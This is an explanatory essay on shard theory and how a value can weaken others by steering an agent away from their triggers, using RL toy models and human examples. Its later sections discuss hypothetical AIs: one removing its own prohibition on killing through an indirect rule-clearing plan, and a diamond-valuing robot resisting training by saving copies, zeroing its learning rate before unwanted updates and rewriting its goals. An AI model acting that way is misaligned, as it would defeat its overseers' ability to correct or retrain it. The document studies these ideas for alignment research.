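# How one value can weaken others by choosing an agent's situations

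## What it means for a value to depend on context

In research on learning agents, "value" often has a broad meaning: a learned influence on decisions. Values in this sense include desires for sweets, good health or a particular friend's company, and considered moral beliefs are only a small part of the class. Many values affect behaviour only in certain situations. For example, a person may go weeks without wanting to smoke, then strongly want to when a colleague opens a packet of cigarettes.

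A value that depends on context can lose influence when the agent avoids the situations that activate it. A person who thinks ahead about her health can stop taking breaks with that colleague, so that the wish to smoke seldom arises and she doesn't have to resist it. Psychologists use the term situation selection for approaching or avoiding a situation because of the emotions or impulses one expects in it. In 2022, researchers working on shard theory, an account of how learning from reward produces values, argued that something similar could happen in any agent that learns this way, human or artificial. A value that works through planning could keep the agent out of situations that activate other values, and those values would weaken without being outweighed in a decision. The argument depends on how reward changes a learner, and in particular on which situations the learner learns from.

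### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. In the standard scheme, described in OpenAI's *Part 1*, an agent observes at least part of the state of the world, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that measures how good or bad the state of the world is. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Its return is the reward it accumulates over time, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

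Reward often arrives only after many actions, and the learner has to work out which of them produced it. This problem, which researchers call credit assignment, has no perfect solution. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of how developers train large language models by reinforcement, describes an early method that gives every fragment of a model's answer the same signal, regardless of what the fragment contributed. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a second survey, treats credit assignment as the main bottleneck in this kind of training and says it gets worse as tasks get longer. Training can therefore reinforce steps that came before the reward but did not help produce it.

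How much more likely an action becomes also depends on what the learner expected. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) defines an action's advantage, which is how much better it turned out than expected, as A = R − b, where R is the return the agent got and b is a baseline, in effect the return it could expect from that situation. If the learner expects 2 and gets 5, the advantage is +3, and the action becomes more likely in similar situations. If it gets 1 instead, the advantage is −1, and the action becomes less likely. Once the learner has come to expect 5, a return of 5 gives an advantage of zero and leaves the action about as likely as before, however large the return is.

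In the family of methods called policy gradients, a single step of learning looks roughly like this:

change in θ = α × A × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the agent's adjustable numbers, α is a small step size, and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. The last factor is the direction to move θ to make action a more likely in situation s. The advantage A sets how far to move θ and whether the move makes the action more or less likely.

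The s in that formula is a situation the agent was really in, often because of its own earlier choices. An agent that learns only from its own experience therefore affects what it learns when it chooses where to go. If it never enters a kitchen, it receives no reward in kitchens, so no update from there strengthens or weakens what it would do in one. Suppose a diner expects nothing from any restaurant in town and always goes where she expects the best meal. Her first passable dinner raises her estimate of that restaurant above all the others, so she eats there for the rest of her life, even though there is a better restaurant next door. Designers of learning algorithms add some deliberate exploration to avoid this problem. Some algorithms also learn from recordings of other agents' behaviour, which makes them less dependent on the situations they choose.

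### The baby and the juice pouch

In a 2022 essay on human values, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner used the word "shard" for a value that past reinforcement has built and that becomes active in situations like those in which the reinforcement happened. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), the Center for Human-Compatible AI's short summary of the essay, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward circuitry, and credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts come more readily the next time, and the person has the beginnings of a friendship shard.

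Pope and Turner's longer example is a baby with a pouch of juice. At first the baby understands very little of the world beyond what she senses at the moment. She gets hold of a pouch and drinks. The taste of sugar sets off reward circuitry she was born with, and credit assignment strengthens whatever brain activity had just led her to grab and drink. After some repetitions, she has a reflex to grab juice and drink it when it is in front of her.

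Meanwhile, her brain is learning to predict what she will see and hear next. This gives her a world model, an internal picture of her surroundings that includes things out of view. Suppose the picture includes a juice pouch behind her. She happens to turn round, the sight of the pouch activates the old reflex, and she drinks. Credit now goes both to grabbing the pouch and to turning round when she believes there is juice behind her. The trigger, meaning the feature that activates the influence, used to be the sight of juice, but now it can also be a belief about where the juice is.

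Planning grows out of the same process. The baby's brain can already predict the result of a movement, so following a rule such as "make the movement that should bring a pouch into view" leads to reward, which strengthens the rule. By now she also has other shards, perhaps one for the attention of friendly adults, and they can favour different actions. If she turns to the juice, then back to the adult, then to the juice again, she gets neither. Learning therefore discourages switching back and forth and favours a planner that settles on one course.

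Pope and Turner describe active shards as bidding to influence the planner. When the juice shard is active, it influences the planner in ways that have made juice-getting plans more likely in the past, for instance by bringing a memory of juice to mind. "Bidding" is a metaphor, since a simple shard, when triggered, repeats a kind of influence that worked before. It does not search through possible plans or look for new ways to influence the planner, so there is no special reason to expect a kind of influence that has never happened. Pope and Turner did not specify how the bids combine into a decision or how much weight each one has.

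The baby's early fondness for juice is a context-triggered value, since it influences her decisions only when its trigger is present. Some values become less dependent on context. An adult's concern for her health may be active in most of the situations she meets, and it may lead her to choose plans for their predicted consequences months ahead, which makes it a planning value.

A value's context includes the agent's state of mind as well as its surroundings. *Shard Theory*, a reference entry on a web forum where much of this discussion took place, describes reinforcement as making a shard more likely to activate again given similar "cognitive inputs". These inputs include the baby's belief about the pouch behind her, a memory of yesterday's juice, or an idle thought about juice in an empty room. Because thoughts can trigger a shard, it may still activate after a person leaves the room.

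All of this belongs to a contested research programme that has no agreed precise definition of a shard and no established procedure for finding shards in a brain or neural network. One suggestion for networks is to look for recurring patterns in how reinforcement changes their parameters. Turner, replying to *Unpacking shard theory as hunch question theory and insight*, conceded that calling the work a "theory" at that stage may have been a mistake, and thought it made some informal predictions but no precise ones. Contributors were divided in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a later forum discussion prompted by AI models that write out their reasoning. One judged the theory a fairly good description of how people and current language models make decisions, but a poor guide to more intelligent systems, which might settle into pursuing a single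 goal or collection of goals.

Learned behaviour may also not come in separable pieces. A network's machinery might be so tangled that each reward slightly shifts every tendency, including those that were inactive at the time. The story of the juice pouch also leaves out imitation and what others tell us, from which people learn a great deal. Still, the argument about avoided situations needs much less than the whole of shard theory. It needs only that some situations activate an influence while others do not, and that learning mostly changes an influence when it is active. The first is plain from ordinary life, but the second is an assumption, and the possibility of tangled machinery is a good reason to be wary of it.

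### Overruling and starvation

A student has a games console in her living room, and seeing it triggers a pull to play. She also has a pull towards finishing her degree, which is active most of the day and makes her think about how her evenings will go. On Monday she sits down to work in the living room, sees the console, feels the pull to play, and works anyway. The pull to play has been overruled, meaning that it was active but lost directly to the pull towards finishing her degree.

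On Tuesday she plans her evening over breakfast and decides to work at the library, where she has always got more done. She doesn't see the console all evening, so she feels no urge to play, and she works. If she does the same every day, the urge will stop affecting her life because its trigger never appears. This is starvation, in which a value loses influence because the agent avoids its triggers, without anything having to overrule it.

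She wrote the same number of pages on both evenings, but learning could change her pull to play only on Monday, when the pull was active. If she had given in and enjoyed the game more than she expected, the pull would have grown. If the game had bored her, it would have shrunk. On Tuesday the pull was inactive, so it was neither reinforced nor discouraged.

In practice, starving a value and overruling it can overlap. If the student pictures the game while planning her evening at breakfast, the thought may trigger the pull to play. Choosing the library then means overruling that pull, only twelve hours earlier and probably while it is weaker. Pure starvation requires that she choose the library while the pull is inactive.

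### Three measures of weakening

Whether a month of evenings in the library has weakened the pull to play depends on which of three quantities we mean. Expression is how often a value affects what the agent does. Relative influence is a value's share of the decision when it competes with others. Stored strength is how strongly the value would influence the agent if its trigger appeared now.

Some made-up numbers can illustrate how these differ. Suppose the sight of the console pulls on the student with strength 4, the degree pulls with strength 6, and her chance of playing is the game's share of the total. In the living room that share is 4 out of 10, so in a typical week of five evenings she plays on two. Then she moves to the library. The table compares her old routine with three things that might be true of her a month later.

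| | Living room | Library, nothing else changed | Library, pull of the degree has grown to 12 | Library, pull to play has faded to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression (evenings of play per week) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative influence if the console appeared | 40% | 40% | 25% | 14% |
| Stored strength of the pull to play | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Expression drops to zero as soon as she changes her routine. If nothing else has changed, the stored strength is still 4 after a month without playing, and she is just as likely as before to play during an evening at a friend's flat where there is a console.

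If the pull of the degree has doubled in the meantime, perhaps because good marks kept reinforcing it, the game has lost relative influence though its own pull has not weakened. The student would now choose the game on one evening in four at the friend's flat. This loss also depends on the strength of the degree's pull, so if she became disillusioned with her degree, the game would regain its old share without any further play. The game's own pull has faded only if its stored strength has fallen, as in the last column.

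We can't tell from her record at the library which of these possibilities is true, because it would be all zeros in every case. To find out, somebody would have to put a console in front of her and see what she does over several evenings. Even that test could change the pull it measures, because the pull would strengthen again each evening she played and enjoyed it more than she expected.

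## The health value and the candy store

A woman passes a candy store on her way home from work. Near the store she wants candy, and the rest of the day she hardly thinks about it. She also cares about her health, and this concern is active in most situations, including when she plans her route. The argument about avoided situations, which appeared in December 2022 among shard theory's main claims, uses this kind of case. It has six steps:

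1. Her pull towards candy is a context-triggered value, and her concern for her health is a planning value.
2. When she plans her walk home, she can foresee that passing the store will make her want candy and that she will probably buy some.
3. Buying candy would be bad for her health, so she takes another street.
4. Because she is never near the store, her pull towards candy receives no reinforcement.
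5. Her concern for her health still influences many decisions and still receives reinforcement.
6. Training may also remove what the learner doesn't use. In a neural network this could happen through regularisation, which is any pressure during training towards a simpler network. A common form, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step.

The pull towards candy therefore loses influence, although it has never lost a direct contest with the health value. Shard theorists went further and expected that values capable of planning would end up controlling the agent, though even sympathetic readers thought that values might merge instead of one taking control from another.

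### Foreseeing an impulse

The woman can avoid the store for the sake of her health only if she can predict a desire that she doesn't have yet. Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, described how a learner could acquire this ability. Suppose Turner wants pretzels only when he is near a bag of them, and he imagines walking past a bag on his way out of the house. If he relies on his current desires, he will wrongly predict that he leaves without eating any. A learner that keeps trying to predict what it will observe next makes mistakes like this until it learns which situations activate which of its values, even if it has no interest in self-control.

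The example comes from an invented story about training an AI to care about diamonds, and Turner warned that many of the story's details would be wrong. It plausibly explains where the woman's foresight came from, but it isn't evidence that artificial learners have foresight.

Later in the story the AI learns to predict how reward will change its own values, which is harder. It then turns down plans that would make it care less about diamonds, because it expects those plans to lead to fewer diamonds. The woman could likewise take the other street because she expects to eat candy tonight if she passes the store, or because she expects that eating candy tonight will make her want it more next month. The argument depends only on the first reason, so she can weaken her pull towards candy without knowing it. The second reason, a worry about value drift, would keep her away even on a day when one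 bag of candy would do her no harm.

Some values that oppose candy couldn't keep her away from the store. Suppose that instead of a concern for her health she had only a rule, "if about to eat candy, stop". The rule would become active at the counter, long after she had chosen her street. Turner's *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions* uses the example of an AI that has learned not to kill people. Turner expected such a prohibition to stay primitive. The baby's fondness for juice could grow into planning because each new step brought her more reinforcement. Obeying a prohibition doesn't lead to more occasions for obeying it, so the prohibition has no comparable way to grow. Turner called these his current guesses and intuitions. One commenter thought that prohibitions could develop the same way if they were easy to break by accident, since avoiding the accident would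 then take skill.

The detour also makes the woman's walk longer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that she considers buying candy ten times as bad as the longer walk. The detour is then worth taking only if she thinks she would otherwise buy candy more than one time in ten. She therefore avoids the store only while she expects the candy to tempt her fairly strongly.

### A lead that grows

A small mathematical model accompanied the argument in 2022. Each value produces a single number, called a logit, and the agent follows one value's advice at each decision. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With two values, the probability of following the candy value is

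P(candy) = eᶜ / (eᶜ + eʰ) = 1 / (1 + eʰ⁻ᶜ)

where c is the logit of the candy value and h is the logit of the health value. The probability depends only on the difference between them, unlike the student's chance of playing her game, which depended on the game's share of the total.

Suppose both logits start at 2, so each value gets half of the decisions. If reinforcement raises the health value's logit to 5 and leaves the candy value's at 2, the health value's lead of 3 reduces the candy value's share to 4.7%. If the health value's logit reaches 7, its lead is 5 and the candy value gets 0.7%. The candy value's logit stays at 2 throughout, so it has lost relative influence but no stored strength.

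This example assumes that the health value rises. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026), a set of small models from an AI alignment research group, describes learning that might produce this rise. In these models, each option's logit changes in proportion to the option's probability multiplied by its advantage. Suppose an agent chooses option A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. A and B each earn 1 and C earns nothing, so the average reward is 0.8 and A and B each have an advantage of 0.2. Before multiplying by the step size, A's logit grows by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and B's by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A gains more than B only because the agent chooses it more often.

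Geodesic proved that when two options are equally good and a worse one exists, the option that starts ahead keeps increasing its lead over the other. The group then applied the same mathematics to an imagined AI with two motives that led to equally good behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. The motive that was more common at the start came to dominate. If the woman's concern for her health and her love of candy led to equally rewarding lives, a small early lead for health could grow in the same way, even if she never avoided anything.

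The result changes when the weaker value leads to more reward. Suppose following the health value earns 0.8 on average and following the candy value earns 1. In the exact version of Geodesic's model, the option with the highest reward always wins in the end, however small its initial share, but this may take a long time. When the candy value has 0.7% of the decisions, its logit grows about 38 times more slowly than when it has half of them. When Geodesic simulated learning from small samples instead, runs with the same starting point often ended differently, depending on which options the agent happened to try first.

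In both models, the two values take part in every decision, so neither model includes a store that the woman could avoid. The models describe one value outgrowing another, which could happen to someone who walked past the store every day. They also leave the candy value with a few decisions, which are enough for it to recover if candy is rewarding. Avoiding the store can reduce the candy value's opportunities to zero, and then it cannot recover, however rewarding candy is.

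### Adding the store

A made-up rule can put situations back into the arithmetic. Let w be a value's stored strength, and let it change at each step of learning by

change in w = η(pg − λw)

where η is a small step size, p is the visit rate (the fraction of steps that the agent spends in situations that activate the value), g is the reinforcement that each visit gives, and λ is the rate of decay. The first term strengthens the value when the agent visits, and the second weakens it all the time, whether the agent visits or not. *Physics of RL*, a toy model of how habits of reasoning spread in AI training, includes something like the first term, since it assumes that a skill improves faster the more often the agent uses it.

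The value stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens at w = pg/λ. Suppose g is 1 and λ is 0.1. If the woman spends half her steps near candy, her pull towards candy settles at 0.5 × 1 / 0.1 = 5. If she spends a tenth as many steps there, it settles at 0.5, a tenth of its old strength.

An unvisited value shrinks slowly. With η = 0.0001, it loses one part in 100,000 at each step, so it takes about 69,000 steps to halve. The table shows how a pull that starts at 5 changes over time.

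| | At the start | After 69,000 steps | After 200,000 steps | After 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No visits, decay of 0.1 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| A tenth of the old visits, decay of 0.1 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| No visits, no decay | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| A tenth of the old visits, no decay | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

Avoiding the candy store only removes a source of growth for the candy value. Without decay, that value never weakens if the agent stays away, and it keeps growing if the agent visits a few times. It fades only if something else weakens it at the same time, so the remark about regularisation matters more to the argument than its place at the end suggests.

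The woman's pull towards candy won't fade to zero, because the detour takes effort. Suppose her health value stays at 5 and her choice at the store follows the softmax. At first she would buy candy half of the times she passed, so she takes the other street. After about 58,000 steps, her pull towards candy has decayed to 2.8, and she would buy candy only one time in ten. The detour is then no longer worth the effort, so she starts walking past the store again. These visits strengthen the pull, which will hover around 2.8.

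This assumes that she notices the change in herself. If she still believes that she would buy candy half of the time, she will keep avoiding the store and never learn that she is wrong. Her pull towards candy could then fade completely, so a slightly inaccurate view of her own desires would weaken that value more than an accurate one would.

### What she learns in other places

The rule treats the strength of each value as separate, but in a tangled network, learning in one situation can change what the agent would do in another.

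Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) worked this out exactly in *Ray Interference* for a very small learner with two situations and two actions. The first action earns a reward of 1 in the first situation and nothing in the second, and the second action does the reverse. Some of the learner's parameters affect only one situation, but one parameter sets a general leaning towards one action or the other in both. When the learner improves in the second situation, it also shifts this leaning towards the second action, which is the wrong one in the first situation.

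Suppose the learner has a 50% chance of choosing correctly in each situation and from then on meets only the second. Under Schaul and colleagues' equations, it at first loses one percentage point in the first situation for every two it gains in the second. If the learner had separate parameters for each situation, it would lose nothing in the first. The woman's pull towards candy could weaken in the same way without any decay. If she spends her days turning down biscuits at work and dessert at dinner, she may develop a general leaning towards refusing sweets, which would affect what she does if she ever passed the store.

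Learning in other situations can also strengthen a response that the agent never practises. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes experiments in which language models played games where a familiar key usually worked but a hammer was sometimes the better choice. In one run, the model never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching to the hammer under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. How often a model had tried the hammer at a particular decision barely predicted whether that decision improved. Whether the run as a whole had begun to learn the switch was a much better predictor.

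That result is a serious problem for the claim that values stay as they were in places the agent avoids. A woman who stays away from the candy store but eats ice cream at home every evening may want candy more than before when she next passes the store. To weaken the value, she may have to avoid everything that her brain treats as similar to candy. The same experiments also partly support the argument. When the earlier training material seldom contained the switch, reinforcement learning made the models stick more firmly to the key. An option can therefore lose out from lack of practice, but practice in many related situations may count.

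### When success brings no surprise

The argument also holds only if the health value keeps receiving reinforcement after the woman starts avoiding the store. If her plan works every evening, she will soon expect it to work. The advantage will then be zero, and avoiding the store again won't strengthen her concern for her health.

The commenter tailcalled made a more general version of this point in reply to *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions*. Reinforcement needs outcomes to vary with what the agent chooses, so a value can stop growing if the agent always gets what it values or never can. A baby near some juice gets it only if she walks up to it, so the juice can reinforce her for seeking it. If she always carried a juice dispenser, she would get juice whatever she did, and nothing would reinforce her for seeking it. The same would be true in a desert, where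 she would get no juice whatever she did.

In Schaul and colleagues' model, the size of the learning signal is proportional to J(1 − J), where J is the probability of choosing correctly. This product is 0.25 when J is 50%, 0.09 when J is 90%, and about 0.01 when J is either 99% or 1%, so a planner that almost always succeeds learns as slowly as one that almost always fails.

This can limit the health value's lead in the softmax model. Suppose each successful evening is worth 1 and the woman at first expects 0. After each evening, her expectation moves a tenth of the way towards the result, and her health value grows by a tenth of the advantage. The advantages are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 10, so the health value never grows by more than 1. If the two values began equal, the candy value would still get 27% of the decisions at the store. The lead could reach 3, cutting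 that share to 4.7%, only if the health value's learning rate were three times that of her expectation.

The objection applies to candy as well. A woman who has bought the same candy from the same store for ten years knows exactly how good it is, so another bag doesn't strengthen the pull. But if the pull also decays, visits can restore it. When it weakens a little, she sometimes leaves without buying any, so what she gets again depends on what she does, and a bag of candy can again turn out better than she expected. The pull then recovers until candy is no longer a surprise. Staying away prevents this recovery, so starvation would weaken an old, settled value mainly by leaving its decay uncorrected.

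Evolutionary biologists have a formula for the part that variation plays. In 1970 George Price described how selection changes the average of a trait z in a population:

change in average z = Cov(f, z) / average f

Here f is the number of offspring an individual leaves, and Cov(f, z) is the covariance, which measures how much f and z rise and fall together. If every individual has the same z, or all leave the same number of offspring, the covariance is zero and selection changes nothing. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this equation to the training of language models. It studies traits that the reward doesn't target but that spread because they accompany something the reward does target. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related method for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common.

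According to the equation, the woman's concern for her health grows faster than her love of candy only if it is more active, or has more effect, when things go better than she expected. Being active all day isn't enough, because that includes more disappointing moments as well as more rewarding ones. If her concern is equally active on five good evenings and on five bad ones, the covariance is zero. In Turner's story, the AI's interest in diamonds meets the equation's condition because the trainers place a diamond at the end of every rewarded task and, early on, penalise the AI for approaching other objects. In ordinary life, rewards are less neatly tied to a person's health.

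A planning value is more likely to keep growing when the agent's circumstances keep changing. If the woman moves to a new city, takes a job with irregular hours and injures her knee, her old plans will sometimes fail, and she will again have something to learn from better ones. *Physics of RL* supports this with a model of an AI that trains on many tasks and can approach each one with either a skill specific to that task or a general habit of reasoning about what will earn a reward. When the general habit had an advantage on average and its lessons carried over to other tasks at least as well as those of the specific skills, adding more varied tasks made the habit more likely to win. With enough different tasks, even a habit that started out very rare could win. This gives a reason to expect planning to gain more from a varied life than a fondness for one kind of candy would. However, the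 model leaves out a good deal, such as any help that learning a specific skill might give to the general habit, and *Physics of RL* recommends testing it on small language models before trusting it.

### What each kind of weakening requires

Showing that the candy value will seldom affect what the woman does requires much less than showing that the value itself will fade. The table lists the requirements for each of the three measures.

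| | What has to be true | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Expression falls | She foresees the pull, and avoiding the store is possible and worth the cost | She is surprised by candy elsewhere, or the detour becomes too long |
| Relative influence falls | The health value grows, or the candy value fades | Her plans succeed so regularly that they teach her nothing, and the candy value keeps its strength |
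| Stored strength falls | Unused values decay, or learning in other situations weakens them | There is no decay, or she keeps practising something similar to eating candy |

Expression falls as soon as the woman changes her route, as it did when the student moved to the library. The first three steps of the argument are enough for this kind of weakening and are also the easiest to believe.

A fall in the candy value's relative influence would make her less likely to buy candy if roadworks ever sent her past the store. The fourth step, that the candy value receives no reinforcement, is not enough to cause this fall, because it only stops the candy value from growing. Either the health value must grow, as the fifth step says, or the candy value must decay. The objection about surprise makes the health value's growth doubtful for a planner that has already mastered its circumstances, but not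 for one that is still learning.

Whether stored strength falls depends on the sixth step, or on weakening from what she learns elsewhere. How fast it falls may matter as much. With the made-up numbers above, an agent that took 10,000 learning steps in its life would lose less than a tenth of an unvisited value's strength. Real networks may also forget unused behaviour without deliberate decay, as new learning overwrites old.

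A value can still affect an agent while the agent avoids the value's triggers. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a definition on which the influence of a pattern in an AI's thinking is the degree to which it is counterfactually responsible for what the AI does. If the woman lost her pull towards candy, she would stop making the detour, since she would have no temptation to avoid. By this definition, the pull still influences her walk home every evening, though it makes her walk away from candy. The influence disappears if she comes to take the longer street out of habit, because she would then go that way even if she no longer liked candy.

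## Whether a threatened value can resist or bargain

So far, the woman has weakened the pull towards candy by choosing another street out of concern for her health, at a time when the pull is inactive and can't affect her choice. In a real person, the pull might affect that choice. If thinking about the route made her want candy, she might find reasons to walk past the store after all, or she might compromise by allowing herself candy on Fridays.

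In 2022, Alex Turner published three thought experiments that help clarify when a value could resist in this way and when it could bargain. They concern an atheist with a religious boyfriend, an AI that has learned not to kill, and a robot that cares about diamonds.

### Alice goes to church

In Turner's story, Alice is an atheist and her boyfriend Rick is religious. She finds being with Rick rewarding, so she develops two values, making him happy and winning his approval. Her conversion would achieve both, so both values favour plans that end with it. But if she thought of such a plan openly, her other values would oppose changing her beliefs just to please Rick, and her model of herself predicts this opposition. Instead, she thinks of innocent reasons to go to his church. It would be respectful, the service might be interesting, she would spend more time with Rick, and she could always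 leave if she noticed herself being persuaded. She goes and enjoys the morning. Credit assignment strengthens whatever led her there, a religious value starts to grow, and she eventually converts.

Turner told the story to illustrate value drift, which he defined as a substantial change, caused by reinforcement, in the balance of power among the values that are active in everyday situations. Alice's fondness for Rick changes her other values by taking her somewhere new, without making her avoid anything, whereas the woman's concern for her health changes hers by keeping her away from somewhere familiar.

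A commenter objected that Alice's atheism should have stopped her. In shard theory, all of a person's values draw on one world model. If that model predicts that going to church out of respect will end in conversion, the prediction is as available to her atheism as to her fondness for Rick. Her atheism should then oppose the respectful visit as strongly as it would oppose an open plan to convert. The commenter suspected that the innocent reasons deceive Alice's conscious mind, which shard theory doesn't describe, rather than her atheism.

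Turner replied that some planning is probably unconscious, so one value may use a prediction that never reaches another. He also thought that a value need not be an agent to learn to check whether Alice would carry out a plan if she considered it. He said he was confused about how her other values could miss the plan entirely. He guessed that they partly register it, which would explain why people can learn to rationalise less.

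Another commenter explained the conversion without assuming a plan. In this account, Alice's mind produces fragments of possible futures, and her values respond to each one. Converting gets a poor response, and going to church gets a mixed one. Sitting close to Rick, with the church in the background, gets a good response, and so does imagining how pleased he will be that she came. Even sitting in church and thinking that it is all wrong is acceptable, since that fits her atheism. She combines the fragments that none of her values much opposes and ends up in church on a Sunday morning. Reinforcement then leads to her conversion. Turner said that this account still didn't sound quite right to him, though he would have to think more about why.

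The account without a plan is simpler and explains equally well why Alice converts slowly. Opposition would block any quick route to conversion, leaving only routes on which no single step looks like converting. The two accounts would predict different behavior if the church had no chance of converting her, for example because the services were in a language she doesn't understand. When she found this out, her wish to go should fade if a hidden plan to convert was behind it, but not if she mainly wanted to sit next to Rick. Nobody has run this test, but people often sit through things they don't enjoy to be with a partner, so she would probably still go.

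### Only what comes to mind

In both accounts, Alice's atheism fails to keep her at home because the thoughts that take her to church, such as "Sit next to Rick on Sunday," aren't about God, so they activate her atheism weakly or not at all. More generally, a value can oppose a plan only if thinking about the plan activates that value.

The pull towards candy may still be able to resist, even though "take the other street" is not a thought about candy. The woman can hardly predict that the store will tempt her without thinking about candy, and that thought may trigger the pull, just as picturing the game at breakfast might trigger the student's pull to play.

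Whether the pull could then change her route depends on how strongly the thought triggers it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the pull has a strength of 6 at the store and only 1 when she thinks about the store at her desk, while her concern for her health has a strength of 4 in both places. If each value's chance of determining her choice is its share of the total strength, the pull prevails 60% of the time at the store but only 20% of the time at her desk. Her concern for her health can therefore weaken the pull, even though the pull is stronger at the store, as long as she chooses her route where the pull is mostly inactive. The pull would have an even chance at her desk only if thinking about the store triggered two-thirds of its full strength. After a few weeks, she may take the other street out of habit, without thinking about candy, and then the pull can't affect her route.

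Some values are much harder to starve because they are active in almost every situation. Turner's example is cocaine, whose reward is so large that it creates an unusually strong and widely active value. An addict who plans a day away from the drug will probably feel the craving while planning.

If a value can't keep the agent out of a situation, it might still influence what the agent learns there. Turner imagined a villain who ties you to a chair and stimulates your brain's reward circuitry to make you an addict. Credit assignment works on what is in your mind, whatever is happening around you, so if you could convince yourself at that moment that you were saving a puppy, the reward would strengthen your altruism. Alice could try something similar in church by concentrating on Rick's company, so that the pleasant mornings made her fonder of Rick but not more religious.

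One commenter pointed out that the trick requires an agent to lose touch with reality whenever the reward arrives, so it could only work against rewards that are rare and predictable. Turner agreed that it was impractical for people, but he had started practising a milder version. When a friend praised something he had written, he would focus on the careful thinking behind it to reinforce the thinking more than the wish for praise, though he had only a hunch that this worked.

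### A prohibition that stays simple

In *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions*, Turner expected an AI's prohibition on killing to stay primitive and thought the AI's other values could probably get around it. Suppose the AI also values making paperclips, and the prohibition sometimes gets in the way. If the AI considers deleting the prohibition, it will predict more killing, and this prediction will trigger the prohibition. But a plan to clear out every rule the AI hasn't used for a year might have the same effect without bringing killing to mind. The prohibition would then be inactive while the AI chose the plan that removed it, much as Alice's atheism was when she decided to go to church.

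A prohibition on killing could even cut off its own reinforcement, because it would never be active if the AI learned to arrange its work so that killing never came up as an option. Turner allowed that refraining from killing might reinforce the prohibition slightly, because the AI would escape a penalty it had expected. But that reinforcement would stop once the AI expected to refrain, since escaping the penalty would no longer surprise it.

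Commenters tested the claim on other prohibitions. The commenter who thought a prohibition could develop if it was easy to break by accident compared the juice value with an aversion to mouldy food. Very few possible situations involve drinking juice, so getting juice takes planning, whereas a great many involve no mouldy food, so avoiding it takes little planning. Turner accepted that a prohibition on killing would become more sophisticated in a world where it was easy to kill people by accident. But he thought the frequent danger would come from that world, whereas a fondness for juice itself leads the baby to more chances to drink it. He felt that there was still an important difference, which he couldn't quite articulate.

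The commenter replied that avoiding mouldy food can also take several steps, such as throwing out what is old, shopping and cooking, and that an aversion to it might stop developing only because people soon learn all there is to learn about it. This seems right, and it fits the point that reinforcement needs outcomes to vary with what the agent does. A pilot's aversion to crashing is clearly a prohibition, and pilots spend years learning to plan around it. Another commenter recalled learning as a child that people stop believing you if you lie. Over the years, this lesson grew into something close to a holy commandment, supported by much reasoning about why lying does harm.

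Prohibitions can develop, but one that is easy to obey probably won't. In ordinary circumstances, an AI can avoid killing anyone without effort, so it gets no practice at recognising plans that would break the prohibition indirectly. Turner advised giving the AI a value for protecting and helping people instead. This value would keep leading the AI to people who need help, where the value would be reinforced further. It would also give the AI a reason to look ahead for harm, which makes indirect plans more likely to trigger the value.

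### The robot that cares about diamonds

The robot's values in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* are much better placed to resist. By this stage of the story, the robot can predict how reward will change it. Training keeps rewarding decisions that gain it more power, so its value for power keeps growing relative to its other values. One of these is a value for acquiring diamonds, which is active in most situations and can plan. The robot therefore predicts that it will end up with fewer diamonds if this continues, and it looks for ways to stop the trend.

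A robot can protect its values in several ways that people can't. It can save a copy of itself and arrange to return to that copy if its values change too much. It can limit how strongly any one value activates, or set its learning rate to zero just before an update it doesn't want. It can also try an update on a copy first. Turner noted that a robot might no longer want to undo a change after it has been changed. A return arranged in advance doesn't depend on what the robot will want later.

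These methods protect only the values that influence the robot's decision to use them. Turner listed the robot's main values and the situations in which each is mostly active. The last column of the table adds an inference about which values would be active if the robot planned alone in an empty room.

| Value | When it is mostly active | Active in an empty room? |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring diamonds | Most situations | Yes |
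| Being near diamonds | When the robot could easily bring some close | No |
| Seeing diamonds | When diamonds are nearby | No |
| Producing diamonds | When materials and technology are nearby | No |
| Gaining power | Most situations | Yes |
| Getting reward | Where reward used to be easy to obtain | Probably not |
| Playing video games | When a game is nearby | No |
| Winning video games | During a game | No |
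| Human approval (weak) | Near people, in settings like its early training | No |

Having separate values also makes the robot waste opportunities. Suppose it has a brief chance to acquire 100 diamonds far away, but there are a few diamonds in front of it. The sight of them activates the value for seeing diamonds, so it stays to look and misses its chance. It could have acquired the 100 diamonds first, then come back to look at the others. A robot that followed a single consistent policy would do better by both values.

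Turner therefore expected the robot to rewrite itself to have one fixed set of goals, active everywhere, that gave weight to what its main values had favoured before. He called this a "values handshake" among the values active at the time. A value that is seldom active could be left out. Turner expected the rewritten robot to still care about winning games, but its value for winning games is mostly active during a game. That value could influence the rewrite only if the robot was playing at the time, or if thinking about games was enough to activate it.

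### Merging or starving

The term comes from a story by the writer Scott Alexander, quoted in *Values handshakes*, a reference entry last edited in 2021. A human-made AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meets an alien AI that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. They might fight, but either could lose everything, even the winner might end up badly weakened, and both would put resources into weapons that could have gone into paperclips or thumbtacks. They would do better to make a deal.

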